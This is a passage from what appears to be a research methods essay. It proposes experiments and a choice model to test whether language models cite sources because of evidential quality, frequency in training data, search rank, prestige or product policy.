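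A label swap would show how much a source's name affects citations, but not whether the effect comes from the source's reputation or its frequency in the training data, because prestigious journals are usually also mentioned often. Researchers could separate the two by comparing respected journals that are rarely mentioned with popular magazines that are mentioned often.

To test the effect of exposure, researchers could continue training two copies of an open model on the same text, but give one copy 100 extra passages about each of a set of randomly chosen sources. The passages would mention the source without praising or criticising it. Randomly chosen sources would be no better on average than the rest, so any additional citations would have to come from the extra exposure. If b = 1, the odds of citing a source that had already appeared 10 times would rise by a factor of about 2.8. The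 effect might be larger than if the same passages had been scattered through the original training, because the model would have seen them last.

Nik Khah's method offers a cheaper check that needs no training. It compares how easily two models predict the same sentence when their training data contain it in different amounts. Applied to citations, researchers would give two open models the same choice between sources A and B. If both models respond to quality and exposure equally strongly, quality cancels out:

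difference in log-odds of choosing A = b × [log₁₀(F_A/F_B) in corpus 1 − log₁₀(F_A/F_B) in corpus 2].

If A is ten times as common as B in the first corpus and a tenth as common in the second, the bracketed term equals 2. With b = 0.5, the first model's odds of choosing A would be e¹ (about 2.7) times the second model's.

The effect may be hard to detect. For sentences from the same novel, Nik Khah found a correlation of only −0.08 between differences in exposure and differences in how difficult the sentences were for the models. Above about 1,000 copies, the two corpora largely contained the same famous text, so there was little difference to test.

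A retraction marks a paper as unreliable on a known date, but news of it may increase how often the paper is mentioned. If the quality of the evidence determines what models cite, they should cite the paper less after the retraction, whereas if exposure in training data does, they should cite it more. Researchers could compare models trained before and after the retraction, using similar papers that were not retracted to account for other differences between the models. Climate science may have too few well-known retractions for a precise estimate, so the test could also include retracted medical papers.

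### What each result would mean

In the choice model, the following results would support the five explanations.

| Explanation | Result in the choice model |
|---|---|
| Evidential quality | a is clearly positive, including for strong but obscure sources |
| Training exposure | b is positive at equal quality, rank and prestige |
| Search rank | c is positive |
| Prestige of the label | The term for the journal or publisher is positive |
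| Product policy | The coefficients or choice sets differ between products that use the same model |

Several of these results could easily occur together, so the sizes of the coefficients would matter more than whether each differs from zero. Comparing conditions would also help. If the coefficient a is positive with search on but near zero with search off, the model can probably recognise good evidence when it reads it but does not recall sources by their quality. If b is large with search off but small when the model chooses from a list of titles, exposure mainly affects which papers the model can name.

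A product may cite good sources even if a is near zero. The choice model covers only how the product selects from the pages its search returned, and a good search tool may already have removed the weak ones. Researchers should therefore also compare the quality of the returned pages with that of the wider literature.
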